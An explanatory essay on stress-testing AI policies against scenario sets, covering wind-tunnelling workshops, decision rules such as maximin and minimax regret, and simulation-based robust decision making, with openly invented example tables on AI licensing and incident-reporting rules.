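# Stress-testing AI strategies and policies against sets of scenarios

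## What it means to test a plan against several futures

A stress test checks how a plan would perform in futures that its planners did not assume. Companies, governments and charities run such tests on many kinds of strategies. In AI, the plans include safety research agendas, AI developers' own safety policies, and laws. Each depends on assumptions about how AI will develop, and people who work on AI disagree sharply about them.

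The disagreement matters because a measure that helps in one future can do harm in another. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society much as earlier technologies did. They want societies to build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and keep working, so they favour oversight by several regulators instead of one and competition between developers, including the release of open models that anyone can download. They concede that these measures might make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control. Someone who expects superintelligence might instead prefer to confine powerful AI to a few companies that a government can watch. In the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect, that policy is dangerous because safety then depends on those companies keeping their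 models from leaking. Neither side can therefore adopt the other's plan as a low-risk precaution.

### Scenarios, timelines and deep uncertainty

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, not a prediction that it will. A scenario set is several contrasting scenarios meant to be used together. In *AI preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses a set of five: AI progress slows (Plateau), the market consolidates (Big AI), the United States and China compete (Arms Race), countries cooperate (Diplomacy), or AI systems automate their own improvement (Takeoff). "Takeoff" is also a general term for a period of sharply accelerating AI progress, usually because AI does the AI research. The Centre says policymakers face a "strategic trap" because each scenario demands a different response, so a government that bets heavily on one is unprepared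 for the rest.

Plans for AI also depend heavily on assumptions about timelines and the difficulty of alignment. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as fully automating AI research. A research agenda that needs fifteen years to produce results is worth little if AI reaches that level in three. Hard alignment is the possibility that current methods cannot make advanced AI reliably pursue intended goals. A company that plans to find faults in its models and train them away is assuming, perhaps without stating it, that alignment is not hard in this sense.

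If everyone agreed on how likely each scenario was, a planner could weight the scenarios by probability and pick the plan with the best average result. Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on how actions lead to them. AI policy looks like a clear case. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, sorts current opinion into a "mirage" view, which holds that talk of AI is overhyped, a "normal technology" view, and an "autonomous power" view. People in these camps disagree about what AI is as well as about timelines. Even fairly good evidence about one development can leave its consequences uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but judges that the resulting speed-up in AI capabilities is less well understood. It still recommends some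 preparation, and a stress test is one way to examine which preparations would be worthwhile whether the speed-up is large or small.

### How a test differs from a forecast

A forecaster tries to establish what will happen, or how probable it is. The UK Government Office for Science points out in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that most forecasting models project past trends forward from a fixed view of how the whole system operates. A modeller can vary the inputs to get high, medium and low results, but these results all share the same view of the system, and the system itself may change over longer periods.

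Kees van der Heijden, a former head of scenario planning at the oil company Shell, makes a more radical objection in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*. On the standard account of rational planning, a manager predicts the environment, lists the options, scores each one in that environment and carries out the best. If the future is uncertain, the manager assigns probabilities to the possible environments and averages each option's scores accordingly. Van der Heijden replies that probabilities make sense for weather or dice, where there is a record or a law of nature to draw on, but that strategic questions are one-offs. He calls probabilities for one-off events "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless", because the expert who gives them is reasoning by analogy with some other event and nobody can check whether the analogy holds.

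Forecasters do put probabilities on unique events, and anyone can score them over many questions by checking whether the things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But where well-informed people give very different probabilities, a plan should not depend on one of them being right. That is enough to justify a stress test, in which the planner looks for actions that hold up across many futures. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) contrasts this approach with "predict-then-act" planning, which needs an accurate forecast.

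A stress test shows where a plan fails but not how likely it is to fail. Failing in one of four scenarios does not mean a plan has a 25% chance of failing, because the person who chose four scenarios could have chosen six.

Building scenarios is a separate job from testing a plan against them. Van der Heijden complains that many scenario workshops end with the question "So what?" unanswered, because participants have learned something about the world but have no method for turning it into a decision. A stress test provides that method, but only if the plan is specific enough to fail. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet therefore advises officials to use the technique only once they have a set of scenarios and reasonably well-developed options.

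### The wind tunnel

Shell did much to bring scenarios into corporate planning. In 1965 it introduced a planning system that covered the next six years, the first in detail and the other five in less detail. It ran its first scenario exercise in 1967, and over the following decades other multinational companies adopted scenarios covering the next fifteen to thirty years.

Wind-tunnelling is a stress test that rates every option against every scenario in a set, usually in a workshop. The name comes from aircraft design. As van der Heijden explains, engineers cannot derive an aircraft's behaviour from equations alone, and the aircraft has to climb, cruise, land and cope with crosswinds. So they test a model in a wind tunnel under varied conditions, measure the results, change the model and test it again. In planning, the strategy replaces the model and the scenarios replace the wind. Van der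 Heijden emphasises repetition. Designers keep the tunnel available even after the prototype exists, and he argues that strategists should likewise expect to test their strategies again.

One weakness of the comparison is that a wind tunnel measures forces that don't depend on the engineer's hopes, while a planning workshop collects opinions. Those opinions often come from the people who wrote the plan, which leaves room for confirmation bias.

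Van der Heijden's example is a multinational company under pressure to leave South Africa in the early 1990s. Its managers could withdraw, carry on as before, make only short-term investments, or invest for the long term. They set these options against four scenarios. In Ostrich, a non-representative government stays in power. In Lame Duck, there is a long transition under a weak government. In Icarus, a popular government spends more than it can sustain. In Flamingos, conditions improve slowly and the country's groups rise together. The options form the rows of a table and the scenarios form the columns. Van der Heijden tells managers to read across each row, because the spread of results gives an impression of that option's risk. He also warns them against picking a "most likely" column, because that would bring back the single forecast the exercise was supposed to replace.

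Decision theorists have formal rules for choosing between the options. In van der Heijden's experience, most management teams avoid weighted scores and keep reworking the options until the choice becomes clear.

### The Government Office for Science procedure

The Government Office for Science turned this into a workshop that a policy team can run, using the facilitation worksheet *Policy Stress-testing* (2024). The office suggests inviting up to sixteen people who have responsibility for the policy. The session takes two hours and twenty-five minutes, including a coffee break.

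In the first twenty minutes, a facilitator explains how the scenarios were developed and hands out one page on each. There are usually four. To build them, a team picks two important, uncertain questions that do not depend on each other, describes the two extreme answers to each, and creates one scenario for each combination of answers.

The facilitator then takes ten minutes to present the options and check that everyone understands what the policy is for. Participants can add their own options at this stage.

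The testing then takes an hour, ideally with four groups, one for each scenario. Each group imagines that the world is as its handout describes and gives every option one of three ratings. On the office's blank template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), these are "Robust", "Modify" and "Will not work". The group must be ready to defend its ratings, and it may not change the scenario to make a policy work better. This rule is important because the easiest way to rescue a favourite policy is to assume that the scenario would be less difficult than described.

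In the last half hour, the facilitator draws up the table, fills in each group's ratings, and leads a discussion of what they imply for the options.

The rating scale deserves some suspicion because its worst rating is "redundant" in the main toolkit but "Will not work" in the template. A redundant policy addresses a problem that does not arise in the scenario, and keeping it may cost little, whereas a policy that will not work leaves a real problem unsolved. *Anticipating Futures*, the International Civil Society Centre's guide for charities, defines relevance (whether this part of the strategy still matters in the scenario) separately from effectiveness (whether it can achieve its results there), but then has participants combine the two into one mark.

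The other problem is that each column comes from a different group. If an option scores "Robust" in one scenario and "Modify" in the next, the difference may come from the scenarios or from one group rating more strictly. The Centre's version avoids this by having every group rate the whole strategy in all the scenarios and then compare tables. It takes about as long, at two to two and a half hours.

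The choice of scenarios limits what a stress test can find. The International Civil Society Centre asks for scenarios that are relevant, plausible, different in kind from one another, and somewhat uncomfortable. It strongly recommends including at least one severe disruption, because participants tend to imagine only gradual change. Van der Heijden is more cautious and would leave out a worldwide nuclear war, for instance, because few organisations would ever plan around it. This disagreement matters for AI because planners can differ over whether a takeoff scenario is essential or impractical. A law that nobody has tested against a takeoff may still be a good law, but its rating doesn't show how it would perform in one.

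### One rule in the table

Rules on reporting AI incidents are a convenient example. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy describes two American laws in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss-of-control events. New York's RAISE Act requires notification within about 72 hours.

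Suppose a government is considering a simple rule of this type, and its two uncertainties are how fast AI progresses and how many organisations hold the most capable models. The ratings below are invented for illustration, and participants in a real workshop might dispute several of them.

| Policy option | Slow progress, few holders | Slow progress, many holders | Takeoff, few holders | Takeoff, many holders |
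|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers report critical incidents within 72 hours | Robust | Modify | Modify | Will not work |
| 2. Everyone who runs a powerful model reports within 24 hours, including on internal use | Modify | Robust | Robust | Modify |
| 3. Option 1 now, with option 2 taking effect once a stated condition holds | Robust | Robust | Modify | Modify |

Option 1 suits a world with a few well-known developers and a regulator that has time to read their reports. It works less well when thousands of organisations run downloaded models, because an organisation that suffers an incident may not be a developer and so would not have to report it. In a takeoff, the model may already have a successor by the time the 72-hour deadline arrives. If both changes happen at once, the regulator misses most incidents and learns of the rest too late.

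Option 2 fixes most of that, but in the first column it adds a burden on many businesses for little gain. Option 3 avoids that burden as long as the world stays calm. It is weakest in a takeoff, when the regulator has very little time to notice that the condition holds and act on it.

### Keep, amend, or attach a condition

A robust option performs acceptably across all or most of the scenarios, and the natural response is to keep it. None of the three rows above qualifies without reservation, although Narayanan and Kapoor include requirements to report adverse events among the measures that would help "regardless of the future of AI". They may well be right about reporting in general, but a particular rule also sets a deadline and defines who must report, and those are the parts that fail. The more broadly a planner words an option, the easier it is to rate as robust. Robust strategies can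 also be less ambitious. Van der Heijden describes them as inherently conservative, with protection against losses and only modest returns.

If an option does well in some scenarios and badly in others, the team can amend it, as option 2 amends option 1. The International Civil Society Centre labels any part of a strategy with middling or heavily mixed marks "adapt". The team should test the amended option against all the scenarios again, because the change may make it do worse in some where it had done well. The Government Office for Science calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and expects complex policies to need several rounds.

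The remaining possibility is to leave the option unchanged for now and set a condition for changing it later. This requires a signpost, an indicator that someone monitors over time, and a trigger, the value at which the plan changes. For option 3, the signpost might be the share of known incidents that involve models run by someone other than their developer, and the trigger might be a quarter. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists this among the main products of wind-tunnelling, after which officials should know which outside events would require an adjustment, how to monitor for them, and what the adjustment would be.

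Van der Heijden says a flexible strategy succeeds only if the decision-maker already understands how it will change in each scenario, watches for signs of which scenario is unfolding, and can respond quickly. A promise to "review the policy as technology develops" meets none of these requirements.

Some writers would design AI policy as a whole so that it can be adjusted later. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly would pursue measures that might make superintelligence harder to control cautiously, while governments become better prepared to change course.

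The Centre's guide recommends dropping options that fail in every scenario. The British toolkit recommends revising them, though its diagram uses the word "Reject". Teams at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) instead use wind-tunnelling to list the risks to a programme, which they rank by impact and by how much influence the teams have over each.

### Two real tests

The Government Office for Science ran its workshop for the Environment Agency, the environmental regulator for England, and for the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. The aim was to explore ways of making environmental monitoring, such as real-time monitoring by networked sensors, more resilient to future change. The scenarios came from the office's report *Wireless 2030* (2023), on the demand for wireless connections in public services. Its researchers began with 63 drivers of change, narrowed them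 to the 26 most critical and uncertain, and grouped those into two axes, the level of technological innovation and people's attitudes to connectivity.

In Slow Progress both are low, and people who opt out of digital living lose access to key services. In Unmet Promises people want advanced services that the technology cannot yet deliver. Us and Them has plenty of innovation, but companies concentrate it where they can make the most money. In Seamless Citizen the public embraces full digitisation and advanced networks reach the whole country, though this takes some personal data and energy and does some harm to mental health.

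The report also estimates how much data each public service would need to move in each world, which gives an idea of what such a test can detect. Urban environmental monitoring would need about 11 terabits per second in Seamless Citizen and 2.9 in Slow Progress. Rural monitoring would need roughly a millionth as much in either world. The office presents the numbers as illustrative. Taken at face value, they suggest that a plan for urban sensors depends heavily on which world arrives, while a bandwidth shortage would barely affect a rural network in any of the four. A team testing a rural plan would do better to look for weak points in coverage or public trust.

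Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, tested AI rules without a workshop. Poudyal examined whether 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia, read together, make clear what people should do when AI takes on a new role. The test used fifteen scenarios, arranged in five families of three steps each. In one family, a student first uses AI to help with drafting, then has it produce an assignment, and finally leaves a whole semester's work to an autonomous system. Applying every scenario to every university gave 75 cases. Poudyal fixed the scenarios, documents and scoring rules before evaluating any cases.

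The documents fully resolved six cases. In another 14, they gave a named authority enough criteria and procedure to decide. The other 55 had no determinate answer. The documents gave an answer or a usable way to reach one in 16 of 25 cases where AI assisted a person, in four where a person delegated a task to it, and in none where it acted autonomously. The most common fault was missing authority, which occurred in 50 cases. In these, the documents named someone to consult, but only in generic terms and without adequate criteria or a process for deciding.

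Poudyal scored every case alone and was deliberately strict, so the figure of 55 partly reflects that strictness. The test also covers only what universities have written down, and staff may handle an unusual case sensibly without a document. But another researcher can repeat the exercise and trace each verdict to a clause, which is rarely possible with a table from a workshop. Poudyal did not average the scores. Each case had to pass on several points, such as who decides and what an affected person can do next. Failing any critical point left the case unresolved, because a clear principle is little use to a student if nobody has the authority to apply it.

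## Rules for choosing an option that holds up across futures

In a finished wind-tunnelling table, one option rarely does best in every scenario, so someone has to decide how to weigh good results in one scenario against bad results in another. Decision theorists have formal rules for this. Few policy teams will follow them exactly, but the rules are precise enough to show where two people who both want a "robust" policy disagree.

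### Four rules

Each rule starts from a set of options, C, and a set of scenarios, S. The payoff w(c, s) is a number that measures how well option c turns out in scenario s. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on decisions under scientific uncertainty, reports a consensus among decision theorists that planners should discard dominated options. Choosing among the remaining options is harder.

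Under maximin, the planner finds each option's worst result and picks the option whose worst result is best:

$$\max_{c \in C}\ \min_{s \in S}\ w(c,s)$$

Under minimax regret, the planner compares each result with the best that any option would have achieved in the same scenario. That gap is the option's regret. The planner finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which it is smallest:

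$$\min_{c \in C}\ \max_{s \in S}\ \left[\max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\right]$$

Under the minimum-standard rule, the planner sets a passing mark, t, and picks the option that reaches it in the largest share of scenarios:

$$\max_{c \in C}\ \frac{\text{number of scenarios in which } w(c,s) \ge t}{\text{number of scenarios in } S}$$

Expected value also needs a probability, π(s), for each scenario. The planner picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average:

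$$\max_{c \in C}\ \sum_{s \in S} \pi(s)\, w(c,s)$$

Expected value goes back to the 1700s. In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues trace maximin to Abraham Wald in 1950, minimax regret to Leonard Savage in 1951, and the minimum-standard rule to Starr's "domain criterion" of 1963. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out expected value, maximin and minimax regret for decisions about AI.

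Some rules need more precise payoffs than others. A workshop that rates options "Robust", "Modify" or "Will not work" can use maximin or a minimum standard, since both only require ranking results from better to worse. Regret and expected value require numbers, because a planner has to subtract payoffs to calculate regret and average them to calculate expected value.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is choosing between strict licensing (developers need permission to build the most capable models), light-touch rules, and modest transparency duties. The payoffs in this table, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented, as are the probabilities used to calculate expected values: 0.6 for slow progress, 0.3 for continued progress, and 0.1 for takeoff.

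| Policy (invented payoffs) | Slow progress | Continued progress | Takeoff | Worst case | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing | 35 | 60 | 100 | 35 | 55 | 49 |
| Light-touch rules | 90 | 55 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 71 |
| Modest transparency duties | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

No option dominates another, so the planner needs a rule. Maximin favours transparency duties, because their worst case is 40.

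To calculate regret, the planner first finds the best payoffs in each column, which are 90, 60 and 100. Licensing falls 55 short of the best in slow progress and is the best option in the other two scenarios. Light-touch rules fall short by 0, 5 and 95, and transparency duties by 50, 20 and 60. Licensing therefore has the smallest maximum regret.

Expected value favours light-touch rules by a wide margin, 71 to 49, because the planner has put most of the probability on slow progress.

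*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret. Maximin suits someone who wants to limit how bad the outcome can be, while minimax regret suits someone who wants to limit the loss from guessing wrong about the future. In the table, licensing ranks below transparency duties under maximin because it scores five points lower in slow progress, and its 60-point advantage in takeoff doesn't affect the ranking.

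The policy favoured by the minimum-standard rule depends on the standard. If a policy must score at least 40, transparency duties pass in all three scenarios and the other two policies pass in two each. At 50, transparency duties fail in every scenario, and licensing ties with light-touch rules. At 60, licensing ranks first on its own. Reporting that a policy "meets the standard in most futures" therefore means very little unless the planner also gives the standard. McPhail and colleagues similarly note that planners using this rule can be as cautious or as relaxed as they like, depending on where they set the standard.

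So supporters of any of the three policies could use the same nine numbers to call their choice robust. "Robust" has a definite meaning only once the planner has stated the rule, the standard (if the rule uses one) and the scenario set.

The choice of scenarios may matter most. If a planner leaves out the takeoff scenario, four different rules all favour light-touch regulation. It has the best worst case (55), the smallest maximum regret (5) and the highest expected value, and it is the only policy to score at least 50 in both remaining scenarios.

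No set of probabilities for the three scenarios in this table would give transparency duties the highest expected value. A policy halfway between licensing and light-touch rules, with results halfway between theirs, would score 62.5, 57.5 and 52.5, which is better than transparency duties in every scenario. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* shows that minimax regret favours a mixture when a planner can give different treatments to different parts of a population. Here, a mixture with about 63% licensing would cut the maximum regret from 55 to roughly 35. AI law probably cannot be mixed this way, though, because if a government licenses only some developers of powerful models, the others can still cause the harm that licences are supposed to prevent.

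In real cases, the rules do not always disagree this much. McPhail and colleagues review earlier comparisons from environmental planning. Lempert and Collins (2007) got similar results from expected utility, a precautionary approach and a regret-based one, while Herman and colleagues (2015) found that the choice of rule could significantly affect which option ranked first. McPhail and colleagues' explanation is that the rules tend to agree when one option beats another fairly consistently across scenarios, and to disagree when each option does better in different scenarios. AI policies often look like the second case, because a measure that prepares for takeoff may be costly if progress is slow. *How robust is a robust policy?* applies five robustness measures to one European energy policy problem and recommends that analysts use several.

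A planner who uses several rules must still choose between them when they conflict. McPhail and colleagues suggest considering what failure would mean. A city must not run out of water, so its planners should count the futures in which supply meets demand. If they also worry about building an expensive plant that nobody needs, they should measure regret in terms of cost. The same division works for AI policy, with a fixed standard for judging whether a law prevents a catastrophe and regret for judging how much needless regulation it imposes.

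### Can a planner do without probabilities?

Of the four rules, only expected value explicitly requires probabilities, and some proponents of deep-uncertainty methods think this disqualifies it. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an online introduction for policy researchers based on a 2022 talk, argues that expected-utility thinking "becomes useless" without probability distributions. (Expected utility is expected value with each payoff measured by how much the planner values the outcome.) It contrasts dice with one-off events, as van der Heijden does, and expresses doubt that anyone knows how likely developers are to build, test and announce artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) by 2039.

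One reader replied that a planner who knows nothing about the probabilities can give each of n scenarios a probability of 1/n. In the invented table, that gives licensing an expected value of 65, light-touch rules 50 and transparency duties 40. But the result depends on how the planner divides up the future. If the planner splits takeoff into one scenario with few developers and another with many, each of the four scenarios gets a quarter, and the total probability of takeoff rises from a third to a half even though nobody has learned anything new about it. Another commenter objected that equal probabilities suit a person with no evidence either way, whereas people usually have evidence on both sides and don't know how to weigh it. The latter seems to describe the argument about AI timelines better.

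Expected value can still help a planner who works backwards to find the probability that would change the decision. If the probability of continued progress stays at 30%, licensing has a higher expected value than light-touch rules once the probability of takeoff passes about 25%. Two advisers who put takeoff at 5% and 15% should therefore recommend the same policy, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three. If they put it at 10% and 40%, expected value won't settle which policy to choose, but they will know that they need to work on their disagreement about takeoff.

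*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a climate study in which Robalino and Lempert, who use deep-uncertainty methods themselves, mapped the probabilities that would favour a carbon tax alone and those that would favour a tax combined with technology subsidies. The combination was preferable when two probabilities were both moderate or large: that climate change would do great damage, and that the economy would depart from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The comments under *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* contain a milder position than the post. Its writer still uses expected utility in daily life, and mainly objects to running a complex model for a few scenarios, averaging the results and stopping there.

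Critics of these methods argue that planners who say they are avoiding probabilities still bring them in through their choice of scenarios and standards. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad apply this argument to the advice to choose whatever performs acceptably across the widest range of futures. They note that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta had seen the problem in 1972. Ranking options by the number of scenarios in which they are acceptable gives the same order as ranking them by expected value when every scenario is treated as equally likely, an acceptable result is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0.

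The invented table shows this. At a standard of 50, licensing and light-touch rules tie. If takeoff is split into two similar scenarios, licensing wins by three passes to two. If slow progress is split instead, light-touch rules win. So whoever writes the scenarios also sets the weights, probably without intending to.

Duplicating a scenario doesn't affect minimax regret, but that rule also has implicit weights. When there are two options, it always gives the same choice as an expected-value calculation that splits the probability equally between the scenario where the first option loses by the most and the scenario where the second does. Somebody who prefers licensing to light-touch rules because of regret is therefore choosing as if slow progress and takeoff were equally likely and continued progress were impossible. A planner who thinks takeoff is very unlikely might well reject those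 weights if they saw them written down. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives a related result for a planner comparing an existing policy of known value with a proposal whose value lies between two bounds. Minimax regret leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the bounds as the best estimate of the proposal's value.

Ranking options by mean regret is the same as ranking them by expected value with every scenario weighted equally. An option's regret in a scenario is the best payoff available there minus the option's own payoff, and the best payoffs add up to the same total for every option. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) selects a climate policy by minimax regret, citing the rule's history in decision theory and its wide use in environmental research, and also tries choosing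 the policy with the smallest mean regret.

The charge fails against maximin, at least in this example, because no set of probabilities would favour transparency duties, but that is not a reason to use maximin.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider a possible defence, which is that some analysts test options against many probability assignments instead of many scenarios. Starr's original rule, for example, gave every possible assignment equal weight and chose the option that was best under the largest share of them. In the table, licensing is best under about two thirds of the possible assignments and light-touch rules under the rest. Savage objected that a person who weights the assignments can average them into a single probability for each scenario. Here the average is one third each, which is what the analyst wanted to avoid.

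The defence is that these weights are not probabilities, because none of the assignments is the "true" one. The evidence may be too vague for any exact assignment to be correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that true ones exist. They also think the defence doesn't help someone who counts possible states of the world, since exactly one of those must be actual. A workshop team could reply that its four scenarios don't cover every possibility, so a count of them isn't a probability. The team would then need another reason to think that passing in three scenarios is better than passing in two.

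The critics are right about counting and about regret, but that doesn't mean planners should settle on a single set of probabilities, since the advisers who said 10% and 40% have no more reason to agree than before. It is more useful for planners to publish the weights that a choice implies and check whether the choice would still be a good one under other weights that informed people would defend. They can extend the check by simulating many futures or by designing a plan that adapts. It is a separate question whether they should also give extra weight to futures in which their actions would make more difference.

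### When a new option or scenario reverses the ranking

Suppose an official adds a fourth policy to the table: subsidies for AI companies with no new duties. Its invented payoffs are 100 in slow progress, 30 in continued progress and 0 in takeoff. The policy does poorly under the regret rule, with a maximum regret of 100. But it raises the best payoff in slow progress from 90 to 100, which raises the maximum regret of licensing from 55 to 65. The maximum regret of transparency duties stays at 60, because their regret in slow progress rises only from 50 to 60. A government following the rule would now switch from licensing to transparency duties because of an added option that it won't adopt.

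Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler candidate, who loses an election but changes which of the other candidates wins. Minimax regret violates Chernoff's condition, the principle that the right choice from a set of options should still be right when other options are removed. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set, asks students to construct a case of this violation. The other three rules avoid the problem as long as the payoffs, the standard and the probabilities stay fixed. In the example, maximin still favours transparency duties, and light-touch rules still have the highest expected value, at 71 against 69 for subsidies.

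Adding an option changes the regret of the others only if it beats all of them in at least one scenario, which a dominated option never does. *Maximin Safety* (2015) proposes a rule that instead favours options with a large margin above the worst outcome, and under that rule a dominated option can change the choice. With regret, the additions to watch for are options that do very well in one scenario and badly elsewhere. An advocate who wants licensing to look worse has a motive to add one, and the comparison also shifts if the team thinks of a better policy for slow progress. A team that uses regret should therefore fix its list of serious options before it calculates anything, then rerun the table without each of them in turn.

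New scenarios can reverse a regret ranking too. If a team considers only slow progress and continued progress, light-touch rules have a maximum regret of 5, compared with 50 for transparency duties and 55 for licensing. When the team adds takeoff, the maximum regret of light-touch rules rises to 95, and licensing moves from last place to first.

This kind of reversal is easier to defend, because the new column describes something that could happen. The problem is that under minimax regret and maximin, takeoff has the same effect whether its probability is 30% or one in a million. Expected value would discount the remote case almost to nothing. McPhail and colleagues list a compromise that uses the 90th percentile of regret instead of the maximum, which leaves out the most extreme scenarios. That makes sense for an analyst with hundreds of scenarios, but a workshop with four has no meaningful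 90th percentile, so its members have to argue about whether the extreme scenario belongs in the set.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who helped develop deep-uncertainty methods, defend regret because, they argue, decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to the spoiler problem and prefer a fixed standard, especially for global catastrophes. Their example is a runaway greenhouse effect that makes the planet uninhabitable. If nothing could have prevented it, no choice of policy would carry any regret, but it would still be a catastrophe. Similarly, if every policy tested scored 5 in a takeoff scenario, they would all have zero regret in that scenario. A planner who looked only at regret would miss the most important result of the test, that the government needs a policy it hasn't thought of yet.

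## Simulating thousands of futures and planning to adapt

The payoffs in the licensing example were invented. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method that calculates payoffs with a computer model instead. Analysts run a plan through the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then pick out the scenarios worth discussing, which are the ones where the plan fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis "backward", because it starts from a plan and looks for the futures relevant to it.

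### The procedure

Decision-makers first list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, and the measures they will use to judge the outcome. Analysts then build or borrow a model that calculates the outcome from the actions and uncertainties.

Next, the analysts give each uncertainty a plausible range and sample combinations of values. They can't try every combination, since 30 uncertainties with only two values each already give more than a billion. A common shortcut is Latin hypercube sampling, which *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) recommends as an efficient way to cover the whole space of inputs. For 500 runs, the analysts divide each range into 500 slices and use each slice exactly once, so even a modest sample covers the full range of every uncertainty. They then test every plan in every sampled future.

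In scenario discovery, an algorithm searches the resulting large database of successes and failures for a short list of conditions that best separates the two. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and 150 futures share two conditions: takeoff begins within three years, and more than ten developers have the most capable models. If the plan fails in 120 of those 150, the conditions have a coverage of 60% (120 of the 200 failures) and a density of 80% (120 of the 150 futures that meet the conditions). Adding a third condition might narrow the group to 80 futures with 76 failures, which would raise density to 95% but lower coverage to 38%.

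The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one end of one uncertainty's range, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the density of failures. The analyst then decides where to stop. Low coverage means that the plan also fails in many futures the description leaves out, and low density means that the plan succeeds in many of the futures the description includes. Neither number is the probability that the plan will fail, just as a count of failed scenarios in a workshop is not.

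The description identifies a specific vulnerability for the team to fix. They compare the plans' strengths and costs, revise the plan or add a new one, and run the simulations again, repeating these steps until they settle on a plan.

### Carrots and sticks

The climate study by Robalino and Lempert goes through most of this cycle, and Lempert still uses it to demonstrate the method in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025). The study compared four strategies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, both, and neither.

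In the model, producers choose between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. They learn about a new technology by using it or by asking others who have, so a good technology can stay unpopular because few people have tried it. Thirty inputs were uncertain, including how fast costs fall and how much damage climate change does. Robalino and Lempert accepted only combinations of values that reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. A search algorithm looked for combinations that differed as much as possible and produced 1,611 futures. Emissions in the middle of this century varied by up to a factor of ten across these futures, even though they all matched the same past.

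The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two strategies. Scenario-discovery software did not exist yet, so Robalino and Lempert picked the five inputs most strongly correlated with emissions. Four affected how easily a good technology could fail to spread, and the fifth was climate damage. The tax alone did best only where these problems were small. The combination lost little where it was the wrong choice, but the tax alone lost a lot.

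This analysis covered only a few of the 30 inputs, so Robalino and Lempert set the search algorithm to vary the others and look for futures that would overturn their conclusion. The algorithm ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This kind of search is one of the best reasons to use a computer, and workshops seldom include anything like it.

### Signposts, triggers and pathways

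The climate strategies were adaptive, meaning they included rules for how they would change. The tax rose every year but returned to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy used the technology's market share as its signpost, with two thresholds as triggers. It ended if the share passed the higher threshold or was still below the lower one after a set number of years.

A planner can choose signposts by starting from the plan's weak points. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), recommends assumption-based planning, in which an organisation writes down its plan and identifies the "load-bearing" assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if they were false. For each assumption that might fail, the planner can try to make failure less likely, prepare a fallback, and choose a signpost that would show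 the assumption failing. Where several changes may follow one another, planners draw a map of pathways that shows when each measure would stop being good enough, which measures could replace it, and which early choices would rule out later ones.

Planning to adapt can greatly reduce the number of futures in which a plan fails. RAND tested the 2005 water plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California, which had left out climate change. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 futures. Using scenario discovery, RAND traced the failures to a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and climate change cutting imported water more than expected. RAND then tested a version that kept the plan's early steps but had the agency compare projected supply with demand every five years and act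 if the gap passed a threshold. That version failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose it with some additional early investment in recycling and storage, which reduced the failures to 25.

A drought develops slowly enough for five-yearly checks. The licensing example shows what happens when a plan has less time. Suppose the government adds a fourth policy, which begins with light-touch rules and switches to licensing when a trigger is reached. It scores 85 in slow progress and 60 in continued progress. In takeoff it scores 70 if the government notices in time and 10 if it doesn't. If q is the probability of timely notice, the expected score in takeoff is

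$$70q + 10(1-q) = 10 + 60q$$

The best worst case among the original policies was 40, from transparency duties. The adaptive policy beats it only if q is above 0.5. The other rules need different levels of reliability:

| Rule | Policy to beat | Chance of timely notice needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with takeoff at 10% | Light-touch rules (71) | Above 17% |
| Maximin | Transparency duties (worst case 40) | Above 50% |
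| Minimax regret | Strict licensing (largest regret 55) | Above 58% |
| Minimum standard of 50 | Licensing and light-touch rules (two passes each) | At least 67% |

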